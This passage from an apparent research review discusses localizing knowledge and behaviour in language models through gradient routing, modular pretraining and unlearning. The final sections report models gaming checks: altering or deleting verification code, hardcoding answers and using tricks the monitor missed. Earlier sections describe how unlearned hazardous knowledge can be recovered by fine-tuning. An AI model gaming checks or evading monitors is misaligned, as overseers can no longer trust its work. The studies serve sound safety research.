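None of these three studies tested refusal in its main experiments. The closest tasks are two from Han and colleagues' social domain, in which the model judges whether an action is moral or socially appropriate. A model could correctly judge an action to be immoral or inappropriate and still help a user carry it out, just as models can detect harm in a request without refusing it.

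A topic such as programming has its own vocabulary and often its own format, but a rule against helping with harm covers requests as different as chemistry, finance and letters to neighbours, and whether it applies can depend on the user's intent. To refuse a request for a poisonous mixture, a model may need to parse the sentence, predict a physical effect and infer a purpose, which would involve three of the four domains. Refusal may therefore depend on how the model combines several kinds of processing rather than on a group of neurons comparable to those for arithmetic.

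A skill that applies to every topic can still have its own neurons. Grammar applies to nearly every sentence, and language had the most distinct neurons of the four domains. But a model is trained on grammar throughout pretraining, whereas it learns much of its refusal behaviour in a far shorter period of post-training, when it can reuse what it has already learned.

Han and colleagues' method could test this if the tasks varied the topic and the model's response separately. If refusal has its own neurons, a refused request about drugs should share more neurons with a refused request about fraud than with an answered request about drugs. If topic matters more, it should share more with the answered request about drugs. Li and colleagues' comparison of safety regions suggests that topic matters, but they varied only the kind of harm, so their data cannot show whether topic matters more than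 the response.

### Choosing where a model learns

Instead of searching a finished model, developers can try to decide in advance where it will store something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of the network learn from which data. In ordinary training, every example produces gradients that can change weights throughout the network. Gradient routing blocks some of them with a mask m, which the developer sets for each example or token:

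output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here a is an activation, and stop(a) has the same value but passes no gradient back. The output equals a for any mask m, so the mask does not affect the model's prediction. During training, an example's gradient passes through a to the weights that produced it as usual if m = 1, and is blocked at a if m = 0.

Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. They suggest that the labelled examples create useful features in the chosen place, the model then uses those features to predict related text, and the rest of the network is therefore less likely to learn the same thing.

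Absorption matters because nobody can label every hazardous text, and a model learns normally from any that a training-data filter misses. In a small model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues routed stories about forests and trees into extra neurons and then deleted those neurons. When they had labelled only some of these stories, this removed more of what the model had learned about forests and trees than filtering out the labelled ones did, but it also did more damage to the model's performance on other stories. When they had labelled all of them, filtering was better.

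The separation was also far from clean in their largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the part they had set aside for virology raised the loss, the model's prediction error, by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They had to repair the model by briefly training it on web text. They then retrained it on two biology examples to test whether the knowledge would return. After both steps, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

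### Removable knowledge

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage in *Beyond Data Filtering* with selective gradient masking, a variant that masks the gradients of the weights themselves and trains the rest of the model to work without the removable part. They set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, then trained it on Wikipedia.

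| Training text | Removable part during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Switched on | Only the removable part |
| Labelled as another subject | Switched off | Only the rest of the model |
| Unlabelled | Switched on | Both |

Deleting the removable part raised the model's loss on biology more than filtering the training data did, whether the filter left out only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model still kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than it did with the stricter filter. It was slightly weaker overall, as if it had been trained with 5 to 6% less computing power.

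In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part of the model, the rest knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leak became smaller as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny, and the researchers measured loss rather than the ability to carry out a dangerous task.

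Developers may want to restrict several kinds of knowledge independently, for instance to give virologists access to virology but not to cybersecurity. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a separate module for each kind. They trained a model with 800 million parameters that had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and studied how the method scales in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One training run replaces a separate run for each combination of modules, so in their setting with five combinations the method used a fifth of the compute that filtering the training data would need.

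The main measure, the compute ratio, is the share of ordinary training needed to match a model's performance. In a test on children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines scored 0.61 on such stories, meaning it predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. A model that had never seen any stories about deadlines scored 0.65, so removing the module hurt performance about as much as never training on those stories. Both models could still predict them fairly well because most of what that takes also appears in other stories, and the module held only what was particular to its subject.

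Developers also choose how completely to separate the module from the shared weights. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the training batches on the restricted subjects updated the shared weights as well as the module. Raising that share makes the model more competent in those subjects but leaves more of the knowledge outside the module. Some Anthropic researchers took part in the work. The company describes the results as preliminary, has not used the method in any of its production models, and is not sure it ever will.

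### What unlearning leaves behind

Most methods for removing knowledge start with a model that is already trained, so they have no part set up in advance for deletion. One of the best known, RMU, fine-tunes the model to corrupt its internal representations of hazardous text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) found that RMU works mainly by adding a large amount of meaningless activity to the residual stream whenever such text appears. Removing this activity made the model mostly coherent again and recovered a significant part of the hazardous knowledge.

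Other unlearning methods have a similar weakness. A study listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that fine-tuning on the facts an attacker still has could recover 88% of the accuracy a model had before unlearning. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* attributes such recoveries to how little most methods change the weights. The structures that support a capability remain in place, and a little fine-tuning is enough to reconnect them to the output.

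The speed of relearning tests how much of a capability survives outside the removed or suppressed part. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned several of their Wikipedia models on biology until they matched a model trained on everything. The model treated with RMU took 50 steps. The model trained with selective gradient masking took 350, the same as the model trained with the strict filter, so deleting the biology part from the masked model left it hardly more to build on than if it had never seen the subject.

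The original version of gradient routing gave mixed results on a similar test. When Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forest stories, their small model resisted retraining better than one trained on filtered data. With all the stories labelled, filtering was the most robust method, and gradient routing only matched RMU after a correction for the general damage to the model.

Removing knowledge from a model, even completely, does not give it a rule. A model that lacks knowledge of biology has not thereby been trained to decline a question about a pathogen, and may answer it badly. If the user supplies the missing information in the prompt, the model may be able to work with it, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering. A model that reliably refused to help would decline whether or not the prompt supplied the information.

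### A removable part for cheating

Gradient routing can also be applied to a model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues had used it in a very small network that moved around a grid of 25 squares, to separate heading for one kind of target from heading for another. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models and to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend.

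The GRAFT method adds two sets of new MLP neurons to a finished model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags some of the answers in which the model cheats. Flagged answers train only the set to be deleted, and all other answers train both sets. The monitor does not affect the reward, so training does not favour forms of cheating that the monitor misses.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and returned each solution with the code that checked it. The model could alter this code, and the monitor detected only one way of cheating, which was to replace the check with one that always passes. When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged answers, the model stopped doing this but learned to delete a constraint from the check in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers while both sets of neurons were active. Deleting the removable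 set lowered the rate to 1.6%, below the 4.7% measured before training. The share of puzzles the model solved was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

This result does not show that the removable neurons contained cheating in general, because the tricks the monitor missed never became common during training. Six simple tasks for a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, provide a better test. In one of them, the model earned extra reward for inserting "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" into its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". Penalizing flagged answers produced a model that consistently wrote "indeed". Across the six tasks, GRAFT suppressed both the forms of cheating the monitor caught and those it missed.

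How far the cheating generalized in the larger model depended on the prompt. On programming problems in much the same format as the puzzles, Qwen3-8B cheated 39.6% of the time with the removable neurons and 9.9% without them. It mostly wrote the expected answers directly into its code, which had been impossible in the puzzles. Ward and colleagues then tried five formats that differed more from the training. In four of them, the removable neurons hardly increased cheating, and deleting them lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. The neurons evidently held some useful skill as well as a tendency to cheat that was partly tied to one kind of prompt.

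The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. They then told each trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated, while a model trained only on the honest sessions cheated on about 30% of the tasks and one trained without routing cheated on about 80%. They trained only one model with each method, and most methods gave similarly low cheating rates when the model wasn't told to cheat. They point out that ignoring a user's instruction may not be desirable in itself.

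Reward hacking is more like the things rules govern than Spanish or biology is, because a model can do it in many kinds of task. But Ward and colleagues isolated the tendency to cheat, not a rule against cheating. After the deletion, the model may contain nothing that represents such a rule. Refusal is a response the model has to produce, and none of the gradient routing studies described here tried to confine it to its own part of the model.

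Mou and colleagues' safety training with LoRA is a partial precedent, since it stored everything the model learned in detachable weights. But their models had already had assistant training and could presumably recognize many harmful requests without the new weights, so those weights contained only an improvement in refusing, not the whole ability. To isolate refusal, researchers could route examples of it into a prepared part of the model during the original post-training, then delete that part and check whether refusals disappear across unrelated topics while other abilities remain. Developers of open models have little reason to release a model built this way, because anyone with the weights could also delete that part.
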